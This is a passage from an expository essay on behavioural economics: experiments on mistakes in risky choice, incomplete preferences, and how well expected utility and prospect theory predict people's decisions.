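The more doubtful people are, the smaller λ is. Suppose someone cares only about the average payout, has a default of £50 and has a λ of 0.7. A 10% chance of £100 is worth £10 to this person, but they state 0.7 × £10 + 0.3 × £50 = £22. For a 90% chance, they state £78 instead of £90. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights and a straight utility curve would state £19 and £71. So a person who follows expected utility, but isn't sure how to apply it, can state values much like those of a person who follows prospect theory.

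Doubt and flat answers could be correlated because some people are both unsure of themselves and unusual in their tastes. So Enke and Graeber also made some gambles harder to evaluate, for instance by turning one draw into two stages. People became more doubtful and their answers became flatter, which supports the idea that difficulty causes some of the flattening.

One assumption of the model is that doubtful people have a true value that they can't find. But people could also give the same flat answers because they have no exact value, which economists call preference imprecision. Another assumption is that people who express doubt are doubting the quality of their answer. In choices between gambles, they may instead be unsure of winning, even if they have chosen well.

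### Lotteries without the risk

An experimenter can identify mistakes without asking people about them by designing a task with a correct answer. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) did this by removing the risk from lotteries. In one task, people saw 100 boxes, of which 10 contained $25 and 90 contained nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box, picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Tastes for risk can't affect what the mirror is worth, so if people prefer more money to less, any valuation other than $2.50 is a mistake.

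People made the mistakes that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. They overvalued mirrors in which few boxes contained money and undervalued mirrors in which most did, and the pattern reversed for losses. They even seemed loss averse. A mirror with $12 in half the boxes and a loss of $10 in the other half pays a sure $1, but many people wanted a larger prize before they would choose such a mirror over receiving nothing.

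In the main experiment, with 184 people, the pattern of overvaluing and undervaluing was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). For 59% of people, the patterns appeared in mirrors and were no stronger in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk came from the difficulty of working out what complicated options are worth.

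Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in 2025 that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before the tasks, people answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuations of mirrors were correct or close to it, while those of lotteries followed prospect theory. In addition, 21% of people valued some prospect more highly than a strictly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies by other researchers, about 3% did.

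Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depends on using medians. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors departed from the correct amount in the direction of prospect theory. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a careless minority can pull the averages toward the prospect theory pattern while the medians stay correct. Suppose 60 people out of 100 value the $2.50 mirror correctly and 40 give random answers between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, but the average is 0.6 × $2.50 + 0.4 × $12.50 = $6.50. If 90 of the boxes contain $25, the median is the correct $22.50, but the average is $18.50.

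Oprea also points out that about three-quarters of the errors went in the direction of prospect theory, in mirrors and lotteries alike. But random answers between $0 and $25 would go in that direction even more often, an average of 82.5% of the time for mirrors worth 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% of $25. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries holds among people who made no errors on the questions, but people who answer carelessly in one task probably do so in the other, which would also produce a correlation.

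Oprea has a stronger reply to the charge that people mistook mirrors for lotteries. The questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and people had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The error rate on mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. People who made more errors also showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries, where that confusion was impossible. Oprea takes this as a sign that the errors reflected low effort, which is part of what he means by a response to complexity.

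The two sides agree that much of the behaviour in this experiment was error, but they disagree about whether this tells us much about other experiments. Earlier studies had a low rate of incoherent answers, which suggests that they contained less error. Direct choices between a sure amount and a gamble would be better evidence, because random answers pull the results towards 50% and not towards prospect theory. The results so far conflict. Oprea mentions a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with lotteries and with mirrors, but Data Colada reports that Wu found large differences.

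*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) argues that Oprea drew the wrong conclusion even if his findings are correct. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that prospect theory described rational tastes. In 1979 they wrote that the departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the theory on general features of perception, such as people's tendency to judge temperature or brightness against what they are used to. Finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports the theory. Oprea used "preference" only for a ranking that should guide decisions about people's welfare, whereas economists commonly use it for whatever people choose.

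If Wakker is right, a rule can predict people's choices well and still describe their mistakes. He interprets his earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto, which used prospect theory to correct utilities from certainty and probability equivalents, as an attempt to remove errors and recover what people wanted. On this view, people could have expected utility functions that their choices regularly depart from. But the success of the correction doesn't prove that they do, since the same calculation would reconcile the answers even if people endorsed all their probability weights.

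### Three tests of the same choices

If these methods all detect mistakes, they should broadly agree about which choices are mistaken. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice improvable if a planner with the person's information and aims, but a perfect ability to calculate, would have chosen differently.

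In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and some chance of $30. The sure amount was equally often $1 above and $1 below the gamble's average payout, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. In other questions, the researchers divided both chances of winning by five to look for the common ratio effect. In riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people had to calculate from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

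They then looked for mistakes by asking people to fill in the chances and prizes for each option and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and by comparing risky choices with riskless ones. In the table, the common ratio effect is the fall in the share of choices going to the safer option when the chances are cut.

| Comparison in Bernheim and colleagues | Share taking the safer option | Common ratio effect | What the method implies |
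|---|---|---|---|
| Described the options wrongly / correctly | 67% / 75% | 8 / 15 points | Misreading the options doesn't explain the patterns |
| Confidence below 50 / 50 or above | 43% / 78% | −15 / 19 points | It is a mistake not to show the patterns |
| Riskless version / risky version | 64% / 76% | 14 / 17 points | It is a mistake to show them |

The methods therefore can't all reliably identify the same mistakes. Treating low confidence as a sign of a mistake assumes that unconfident people think they may have chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues checked this by asking 600 more people to rate eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence, each with an example. Four of the reasons implied a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut that might have gone wrong. The other four, such as being almost indifferent, did not.

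In risky choices, people gave the top rating to a reason that implied a poor decision 22% of the time, and to a reason that did not imply one 87% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people could give two reasons the same rating.) The most common top-rated reason, in half of the risky choices, was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an 80% chance of $30 may report a confidence of 60 because they might win nothing, even if they are sure they would choose it again. In riskless choices, reasons that implied a poor decision got the top rating 52% of the time.

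More precise wording helped only a little. When the researchers asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences, reasons that implied a poor decision got the top rating in 38% of risky choices. This is a reason not to treat every expression of doubt as an admission of error, though it doesn't refute Enke and Graeber's finding that doubtful people give flatter valuations. Low confidence also doesn't always go with flatter responses. In the main experiment, less confident people responded less strongly to changes in the options when choices were riskless, but more strongly when they were risky.

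The comparison with riskless choices assumes that the same errors cause the patterns in both tasks, but people may mistake the riskless task for a risky one. In one condition, people filled in the chances and prizes just before each choice. In 12% of the riskless tasks, they described at least one option as risky. When they did, they took the "safer" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. Otherwise the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero that correct answers would produce.

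Bernheim and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a display modelled on Oprea's. One condition included a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In that condition, people who did the riskless tasks first took the "safer" option in 53% of them, and the common ratio effect almost vanished. They still chose the smaller payment 27% of the time, but these errors no longer resembled attitudes to risk. People who started with the risky tasks took the safer option in 76% of them and showed a common ratio effect of 10 points. This is good evidence that errors in riskless choices don't explain caution in risky ones. It is weaker evidence about valuations, which Oprea mainly studied, because careless valuations can produce the patterns that prospect theory predicts.

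Checking whether people understand the options requires the weakest assumption, that a choice based on wrong facts is a poor guide to what someone wants. But the check misses other mistakes. In riskless tasks, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly. Some of them seem to have distrusted their arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option that needed a calculation. Such errors could be more common in risky choices, where there is more to work out, and there would be no correct answer to reveal them.

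People who understood the odds may therefore still have made other errors, but they showed caution and the common ratio effect at least as strongly as people who misunderstood the odds. Bernheim and colleagues argue that if these people also calculated correctly and thought about what they wanted, no evidence could show that they wanted the wrong thing. They make the same point about sugary drinks. A researcher can show that someone doesn't know the health risks or has overlooked them, but no further fact can prove a person wrong if they know all the consequences and still think the pleasure is worth it.

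## When people are allowed not to choose

The traveller who can't rank Bangkok against a 60% chance of Cardiff may understand both options perfectly and still neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Most research on mistakes is based on the assumption that this doesn't happen to people who understand the options and think clearly. Ordinary experiments can't detect it, because everyone has to choose, including people who have no preference. Some researchers have therefore let people postpone a choice, answer that they don't know, or leave the decision to chance.

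### A slightly better salary

Suppose someone could train as a nurse or a carpenter and prefers neither career. If they consider the careers equally good, they should prefer nursing with an extra £500 a year to carpentry, because they prefer it to nursing at the original salary and preferences are transitive. Yet many people would still prefer neither. This means they didn't consider the original careers equally good, even though they preferred neither, so their preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

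The same people would notice the £500 at once if they had to choose between nursing with it and nursing without it. This counts against the reply that £500 is too little to notice, just as one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee is too little to taste.

A harder objection to answer is that the person has a definite preference but doesn't know what it is. Perhaps carpentry is worth £3,000 a year more to them than nursing, but they can tell only that the difference is less than £10,000 either way. An extra £500 wouldn't change their ranking or reveal it to them. So the argument shows that the careers aren't equally good, but not that the person has no ranking.

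### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can describe a gap in someone's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Robert Aumann began to develop a theory without this restriction in *Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), where he asked whether it is rational to force a decision on someone who can't rank two options. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main result in 2004. If a person's preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, a set U of utility functions describes them. The person finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when

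expected utility of p ≥ expected utility of q, for every function in U.

If some functions favour p and others favour q, the person can't rank them.

Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the traveller who answered "somewhere between 50% and 70%". Both give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, but one gives Bangkok 0.5 and the other gives it 0.7. Under both, the expected utility of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam equals the chance of Cardiff.

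| Chance of Cardiff | If Bangkok is 0.5 | If Bangkok is 0.7 | The traveller prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| 60% | Lottery | Bangkok | Neither |
| 62% | Lottery | Bangkok | Neither |
| 75% | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery |

Both functions rank the 62% lottery above the 60% lottery, but the improvement doesn't settle the comparison with Bangkok. If the traveller had a single function with Bangkok at 0.6, the 60% lottery would be exactly as good as Bangkok and the 62% lottery would be better.

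An experimenter can still test this theory. A 40% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 under one function and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 under the other. If the theory is right, the traveller will prefer a 30% chance of Cardiff to this gamble, but will be unable to rank the gamble against a 25% chance of Cardiff. So people can have gaps in their preferences and still obey the independence axiom.

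Some of the decision software described earlier also keeps a set of functions, but that set represents the analyst's ignorance, so it shrinks as the person answers more questions. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews methods of this kind. The traveller's set, by contrast, would still contain both functions after a thousand questions.

Gaps in preferences can also come from beliefs. In a model by Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but several probabilities for the same event, and prefers one bet to another only if it is better under all of them. This person has an exact utility for every prize but still can't rank some bets, so experiments on missing preferences need to separate beliefs from tastes.

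Forcing a choice can make a person with gaps in their preferences look irrational. The traveller might pick the 60% lottery over Bangkok on Monday and Bangkok over the 62% lottery on Tuesday. The traveller also prefers the 62% lottery to the 60% one, so the choices form a circle even though the preferences don't. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suspected in 1957 that circular choices often arise this way. If they were right, people should be more consistent when they are free not to choose.

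### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, turned the small-improvement argument into an experiment. As Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, people could either keep both a lottery and a sum of cash open for a week or commit at once to a slightly better version of one of them. Anyone who preferred one option should have committed to the better version of it, and anyone who found them equally good should have been happy to commit to either. Enough people kept both options open for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But a person with complete preferences might also wait if they expected to find out during the week whether they needed the cash.

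Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. People saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from each set, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person chose again from one set, which the experimenters drew at random. One person in four received the headset they chose, and those who had earlier postponed choosing from that set paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second.

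Of the people who were free to postpone, 35% did so at least once. They postponed for nearly half of the sets, which comes to about one choice in six across the whole group.

Among people who could postpone choosing, 71% made choices that fit a single ranking, compared with 57% of those who couldn't. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of being able to postpone, because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. When the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same sets, about 10% of those who could postpone fit a single ranking, and almost none of those who couldn't. Subtracting these rates leaves 61% and 57%. In a further experiment with lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

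A questionnaire about indecisiveness gives better evidence that forcing people to choose makes them contradict themselves. Among the most decisive third of people, 70% were consistent when they had to choose and 72% when they didn't. Among the least decisive third, the figures were 47% and 78%. That 31-point gap is too large to come only from people making fewer choices when they didn't have to choose.

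But some people postponed even when they had no headsets to compare. The first experiment included sets with only one headset, and 58 people postponed at least one of those choices, although waiting could only cost them money. The researchers excluded these people, which left 86 in the group that could postpone, but the main results held with them included. The second experiment had no single-headset sets, so people who postponed for no good reason could have gone unnoticed.

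### "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2"

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) let 639 participants say that they had no ranking, without paying anything or having to choose later. They compared gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer that they didn't know. An algorithm used their rankings to choose a gamble for them in a question they never saw, and it ignored the pairs they couldn't rank. Participants had some reason not to guess, because a guess might lead the algorithm to choose the wrong gamble for them.

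Thirty-nine percent of people answered at least once that they didn't know, but this answer made up only about 3% of all comparisons. People who ever gave it did so in about 7% of their comparisons.

Participants also seemed to distinguish not knowing which gamble they preferred from finding two gambles equally good. When the experimenters offered a gamble against itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to call gambles equal when their payouts were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payouts were further apart. The theory that people have sets of utility functions allows for this, since two utility functions can disagree more about a trade between $11 and $2 than about a trade between $11 and $10.

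Uncertainty about the chances explained little of the result. Among people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% failed to rank at least one pair, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. In a separate experiment, the researchers told people the exact chances, and 37% failed to rank at least one pair. If the answers reveal gaps, most of them are in people's tastes rather than their beliefs.

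The same people also compared the same pairs in a section where they had to choose, and 4.0% of the choices that could form a circle did so. The figure was 1.7% among strict preferences that people stated freely, or 3.3% counting contradictions that involve ties. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of the forced circles to ties and gaps, because 29% of them included a pair that the person had called equal or unrankable when free to do so. But so did 22% of the comparisons without a circle. If those pairs had produced circles only as often as other pairs, there would have been about a tenth fewer circles. So forcing people to choose makes them somewhat less consistent, but gaps seem to cause only a small part of their contradictions here.

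When forced to choose, people also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated freely. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps that people don't know they have, in which case 98% of people have incomplete preferences. The 98% figure isn't very informative, because each person stated about 44 strict preferences on average. Someone with a complete ranking who slipped once in every 15 comparisons would reverse at least one of them 95% of the time. Slips were probably common, since people failed to rank one gamble above another 11% of the time when it paid more whatever the word turned out to be.

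### Ranges and coin tosses

Other researchers ask people directly which choices they are unsure about. In *On Preference Imprecision* (2015), Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer gave people lists that compared one lottery with a sum of money that rose from row to row. For each row, people marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. They then gave a best estimate of where they would switch, and only that estimate affected their pay. Of the participants, 87% marked some rows as unsure, but the experiment gave them no financial reason to mark those rows carefully. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice* (2022), Feldman and Zhou planned to let people defer some of the choices in such lists, so that the experimenter would obtain a range of utilities instead of a single number.

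David Butler and Graham Loomes used ranges to explain preference reversals in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2007). If someone might value a $ bet at anything from $3 to $8, and a P bet at anything from $3.50 to $4, a price picked at random from each range will usually be higher for the $ bet, whichever bet the person would choose. But Cubitt and his colleagues noted that findings differ on how much imprecision contributes to reversals.

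Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that much of the variation in people's answers is deliberate. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), they asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it would be repeated. About 70% gave different answers, mostly when the choice was hard, and they can't have forgotten what they said a moment earlier. Many would pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them.

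Nobody who maximizes expected utility would pay for a coin toss to choose between two options. If one option has a utility of 10 and the other has 12, the toss is worth 11, which is less than taking the better one. If both are worth 10, the toss is also worth 10. Paying for the toss therefore contradicts the strong claim but not the weak one, because a person could have a complete ranking that puts the toss above both options, perhaps as a hedge against choosing badly.

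Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate hedging from gaps in preferences. They offered people repeated choices between a bet with unknown odds and a lottery with known odds that changed each time. People could also leave the choice to chance. Someone with complete preferences would find the bet and the lottery equally good at no more than one of these odds. About half of the people left the choice to chance more than once, and Cettolin and Riedl argue that neither mistakes nor probability weighting can explain this. In a second experiment, about half of those who repeatedly left the choice to chance were never willing to pay to do so, as one would expect if they had no preference. About a third were always willing to pay, which fits a liking for hedging.

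Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that some broad theories of complete preferences allow people to leave several choices in a series to chance. In their own design, the answers contradict even those theories. People saw two shapes and could bet that the left or the right one was larger. For each bet, they stated what chance of winning the same prize would be equally good, and they could give a range instead of a single figure. The computer then drew a chance of winning at random. If it fell inside the range, the person received either the bet or the drawn chance, with equal probability. People also chose directly between the two bets, and could mix them in any proportion.

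Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for each bet, and the computer draws 54%. The person has chosen a coin toss between the left bet and a 54% chance over taking the 54% chance, and has done the same with the right bet. If this person can rank everything, each coin toss must be at least as good as the 54% chance. Someone who likes hedging should then find an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as the 54% chance too. But half of that mixture is the 54% chance, and the other half is split equally between two bets, exactly one of which wins. The chance of winning is therefore 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 50% = 52%, and nobody finds that as good as 54%. There is no contradiction if the person can't rank the options, because choosing a coin toss then doesn't imply that they find it at least as good as the 54% chance.

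The 218 participants mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Finding the bets equally good explained 32% of these mixed rounds, and hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% didn't fit any complete preference that the researchers considered. Almost half of the participants failed at least one of three easy questions, but even among those who passed all three, 26% of mixed rounds didn't fit any of these preferences.

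Results from two pairs of shapes suggest that these gaps come from more than poor eyesight. One pair was squares, and the other was rectangles with almost the same areas. People picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they gave a range for at least one bet in 54% of rounds with the rectangles and only 32% with the squares. Squares differ only in side length, whereas comparing rectangles means weighing a difference in height against a difference in width.

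| Experiment | What people did | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Postponed a choice at a small cost | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Said they didn't know how they ranked a pair | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Left the choice to chance more than once | About 50% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Changed their answer to a question they knew was a repeat | About 70% |
| Halevy and colleagues | Gave answers that don't fit complete preferences, even with hedging | 73% |
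| Cubitt and colleagues | Marked some rows as unsure | 87% |

These figures measure different things, so they are not a range of estimates for how many people have incomplete preferences. People rarely postpone a choice if they have to pay to do so, even though they readily report doubt when doing so is free.

### Laziness, ignorance or no preference

A person may refuse to choose to avoid thinking. Postponing cost little in the headset experiments, because only one person in four could receive a headset and pay the fee. Someone who postponed every choice lost an average of 25p in the first experiment and 12.5p in the second. Eight people postponed all their choices or all but one or two. But if people had generally postponed to save effort, they should have done so more often when a set was larger or when they were getting tired, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no sign of either. In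 the other experiments, people didn't save time by refusing to commit. Nielsen and Rigotti found that "I don't know" took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, although the difference could be due to chance. In Halevy and colleagues, answers that didn't fit complete preferences took longer than those that did.

People may still answer "I don't know" because they can't work something out. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 more people some pairs in which the prizes were complicated formulas containing unknown amounts. About half said they didn't know how to rank such a pair. The researchers took this as a sign that people use the answer honestly, and it probably is. But these people lacked information about the prizes, which has nothing to do with whether they have a utility function for money.

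People may also postpone because they expect to learn what they want. This is most plausible when they have a week to think, as in the experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer. People could try the headsets on before making their final choice in the first headset experiment but not in the second, and they postponed about as often in both. This suggests that most weren't paying for information, though postponing cost only half as much in the second experiment, which may have offset the loss of the trial. In the lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, subjects postponed about as rarely at the end as at the beginning, even though their choices became more consistent. If they postponed because they hadn't yet discovered their preferences, practice should have made them do it less.

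A person could still have a definite preference that they never discover. Mosteller and Nogee's gradual curves are some evidence for this, but the experimenters didn't ask their subjects which bets they couldn't rank. A better test would first find the range of bets each person can't rank, then repeat the choices inside it many times to see whether small improvements in the odds affect their choices. Even then, a person with no preference might choose by some rule, such as taking the lottery with the better odds.

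People who pay for a coin toss are a problem for the hidden-value explanation. If they had a definite preference but only a rough idea of what it was, they would do better to follow their best guess than to pay for a random choice. Hedging is a more natural explanation of their behaviour. People who accept a coin toss but won't pay for it are the most likely to have no preference, though they might also accept a free toss to avoid thinking about the choice.

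Cailloux and Destercke reach a stronger conclusion from systematic changes in people's answers. In one study they describe, people compared a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year with a partial clean-up for $250,000. When people chose directly, 48% favoured the complete clean-up. When others stated what cost would make the two programmes equally good, only 12% gave answers that favoured the complete one. Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as real only if it survives irrelevant changes in presentation, so they conclude that people's preferences are incomplete. But a biased question could produce the same shift in people who have a complete ranking, and their definition rules out that possibility from the start.

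The design by Halevy and colleagues separates gaps in preferences from indifference and hedging, and it doesn't give people time to change their minds. But it concerns beliefs about which shape is larger. Everyone wanted the same prize, so a person could have an exact utility function for money and still give answers that don't fit complete preferences. Experiments on tastes don't yet separate these explanations as clearly.

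Gambles on small sums are also among the easiest things to compare. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people were more often unable to rank gambles that were further apart, and the results with rectangles suggest that people also have more trouble ranking options with more features to weigh. The options in a standard gamble differ much more than two bets on a dictionary word, because a patient has to weigh years of pain against a chance of immediate death. If such differences do make ranking harder, people are likely to have the most trouble with the choices for which health services most need a single number.

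## Predicting choices across time and situations

A health service that relies on the standard gamble assumes that the utility a patient gave in an interview also fits the patient's other decisions, including ones the patient hasn't faced yet. Researchers can test this kind of assumption by fitting a utility function to some choices and checking how well it predicts others. They don't need to settle first whether people have gaps in their preferences.

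### Scoring a theory against the best possible prediction

Some prediction errors are unavoidable. If two people value the same lottery differently, a theory that uses only the lottery's prizes and chances must be wrong about at least one of them. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, allow for this with a score they call completeness:

completeness = (error of a crude rule − error of the theory) / (error of a crude rule − smallest achievable error).

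A theory scores 0% if it predicts no better than the crude rule, and 100% if nobody could predict better from the same information.

They scored prospect theory on the certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for 50 lotteries, half over gains and half over losses. Their crude rule predicts that everyone values a lottery at its average payout. To find the smallest achievable error, they used a lookup table that predicts the average answer for each lottery. They fitted the theory and the table to nine-tenths of the answers at a time and tested them on the remaining tenth. The average squared error was 103.81 for the crude rule, 68.43 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the table. The score is therefore (103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58), which they report as 92%.

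Expected utility seems to do much worse. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), gave it a score of 11%. That figure is rough because the draft left out the step that turns an expected utility back into money, so its fitted exponent of 0.98 implies that people would value a certain $100 at $91. But the 2021 version reports that prospect theory's score hardly changes when a risk-averse form of expected utility replaces the average payout as the crude rule. This suggests that expected utility predicts these answers little better than the average payout does.

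The reason is probably the shape of the answers. In the fitted version of prospect theory, people weigh a 10% chance as if it were about 23% and a 90% chance as if it were about 73%. The draft's version of expected utility used a power curve, which can describe people who undervalue every chance of a prize or people who overvalue every chance, but not people who overvalue some chances and undervalue others.

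A model can also score high because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that prospect theory may score 95% on 25 of these lotteries because it describes people well, or because it can fit almost any pattern of answers. The lookup table is an extreme case, since it scores 100% by having a separate number for each lottery but can't predict anyone's answer to a 51st lottery.

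Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, removes this advantage by not fitting the theories to the data. Einsiedler draws each theory's parameter values at random from the range that earlier research makes plausible, then uses the theory to predict certainty equivalents from the same source. Prospect theory kept 66% of the score it achieves when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%. Expected utility's fitted score was lower to begin with, and prospect theory still predicted best. Fitting therefore accounts for about a third of prospect theory's score, but not for its lead.

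### Nearly 10,000 problems

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared theories using people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. They fitted the theories to about 9,000 of the problems, then used the fitted theories to predict how many people would choose each gamble in the rest.

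The researchers let a neural network learn the utility curve instead of picking a formula for it. For expected utility, the network could learn almost any curve, but it had to weight each utility by its probability and add the results. For prospect theory, it could also learn how people weight probabilities. Another network could combine the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way.

| Model in Peterson and colleagues | What it learns | Problems where it predicts the more popular gamble |
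|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One utility curve and one set of probability weights | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two sets of weights, blended to suit each problem | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |

Expected utility does far better here than its 11% in Zurich would suggest. If a coin toss is the crude rule and the unrestricted network is the best achievable, expected utility achieves (81.4 − 50) / (84.8 − 50), or 90%, of the possible improvement, and prospect theory achieves 93%. Much of the contrast comes from the crude rule. The one used in Zurich already accounted for people's preference for higher average payouts, so predicting that preference did not raise a theory's score, as it does against a coin toss. How well expected utility predicts therefore depends on which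 gambles are used and which rule it is compared with.

Predictions improved most when the value of a gamble could depend on the other gamble it was offered with. No single utility function allows this, so at face value the result counts against even the weak claim.

But part of the improvement may come from a better account of people's errors. The older theories predicted two kinds of choice especially poorly. In one, every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other. Suppose one gamble pays $10 or $11 and the other pays $8 or $9. The difference in utility is small, so a random utility model with the same noise for every pair predicts many mistakes, but people can see at once which gamble is better. A network that takes in both gambles can learn that such choices are easy, even if people's utilities never change. This explanation works less well for the other kind, a choice between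 a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

The mixture of theories predicts almost as well as the unrestricted network and is easier to interpret. It has two utility curves, one loss averse and one symmetric for gains and losses, and two sets of probability weights, one that exaggerates small chances and one that leaves probabilities unchanged. Which utility curve applies depends mainly on the largest and smallest prizes and on how widely the outcomes vary. If individuals switch between curves in this way, an analyst who estimates someone's utilities from one kind of gamble will get them wrong for another.

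When the data covered only as many problems as earlier experiments used, researchers' theories predicted choices better than the networks did. Decision software that can ask a person only a few dozen questions also has little data, so it may do better with a simple theory that is slightly wrong than with a network.

### Predicting a group and describing a person

Most of these scores concern a group's average answer or majority choice. Suppose half of a group value a 50% chance of winning £100 at £30 and the other half value it at £50. A theory that predicts £40 for everyone gets the average right but is wrong by £10 for each person. That is good enough for an insurer forecasting total sales, but not for a doctor who wants to know what one patient would choose.

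In Zurich, even the lookup table typically missed a student's answer by about 8, the square root of 65.58, because it made the same prediction for every student. Prospect theory scored 92% because it captured nearly everything that the lotteries alone could explain, but it still typically missed an individual student's answer by 8.3.

A few of a person's answers help predict the rest. In the 2019 draft, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted their answers to the other 45. Prospect theory's squared error was 57.14, close to the 55.45 of a lookup table for each group, while expected utility's was 86.68. These students and lotteries were only part of the full set, so these errors are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their models to individual participants. The mixture of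 theories had an average squared error of 0.058 on choices not used to fit it, against 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

Letting a theory's parameters differ between people can also expose its weaknesses. Einsiedler treated the range of plausible parameter values as differences between people and found that neither expected utility nor disappointment aversion could produce as much variation as the real answers showed.

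Accurate predictions about one person's choices don't prove that the person uses the theory, because a simple rule, such as always taking the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, can lead to the same choices. The as-if reading doesn't require that people use the theory, but whether they do matters to anyone who wants to know what is in the person's head. New gambles of the same kind won't reveal such a rule, but new situations might.

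### The same person, months or years later

Researchers have mostly tested stability by measuring risk preference, a person's willingness to take risks. These measures are simpler than a full utility function, but if someone's utilities for gambles are stable, their willingness to take risks should be fairly stable too.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from long-running surveys. They estimated how closely different measures agreed and how reliable each one was, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

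| Type of measure in Bagaïni and colleagues | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

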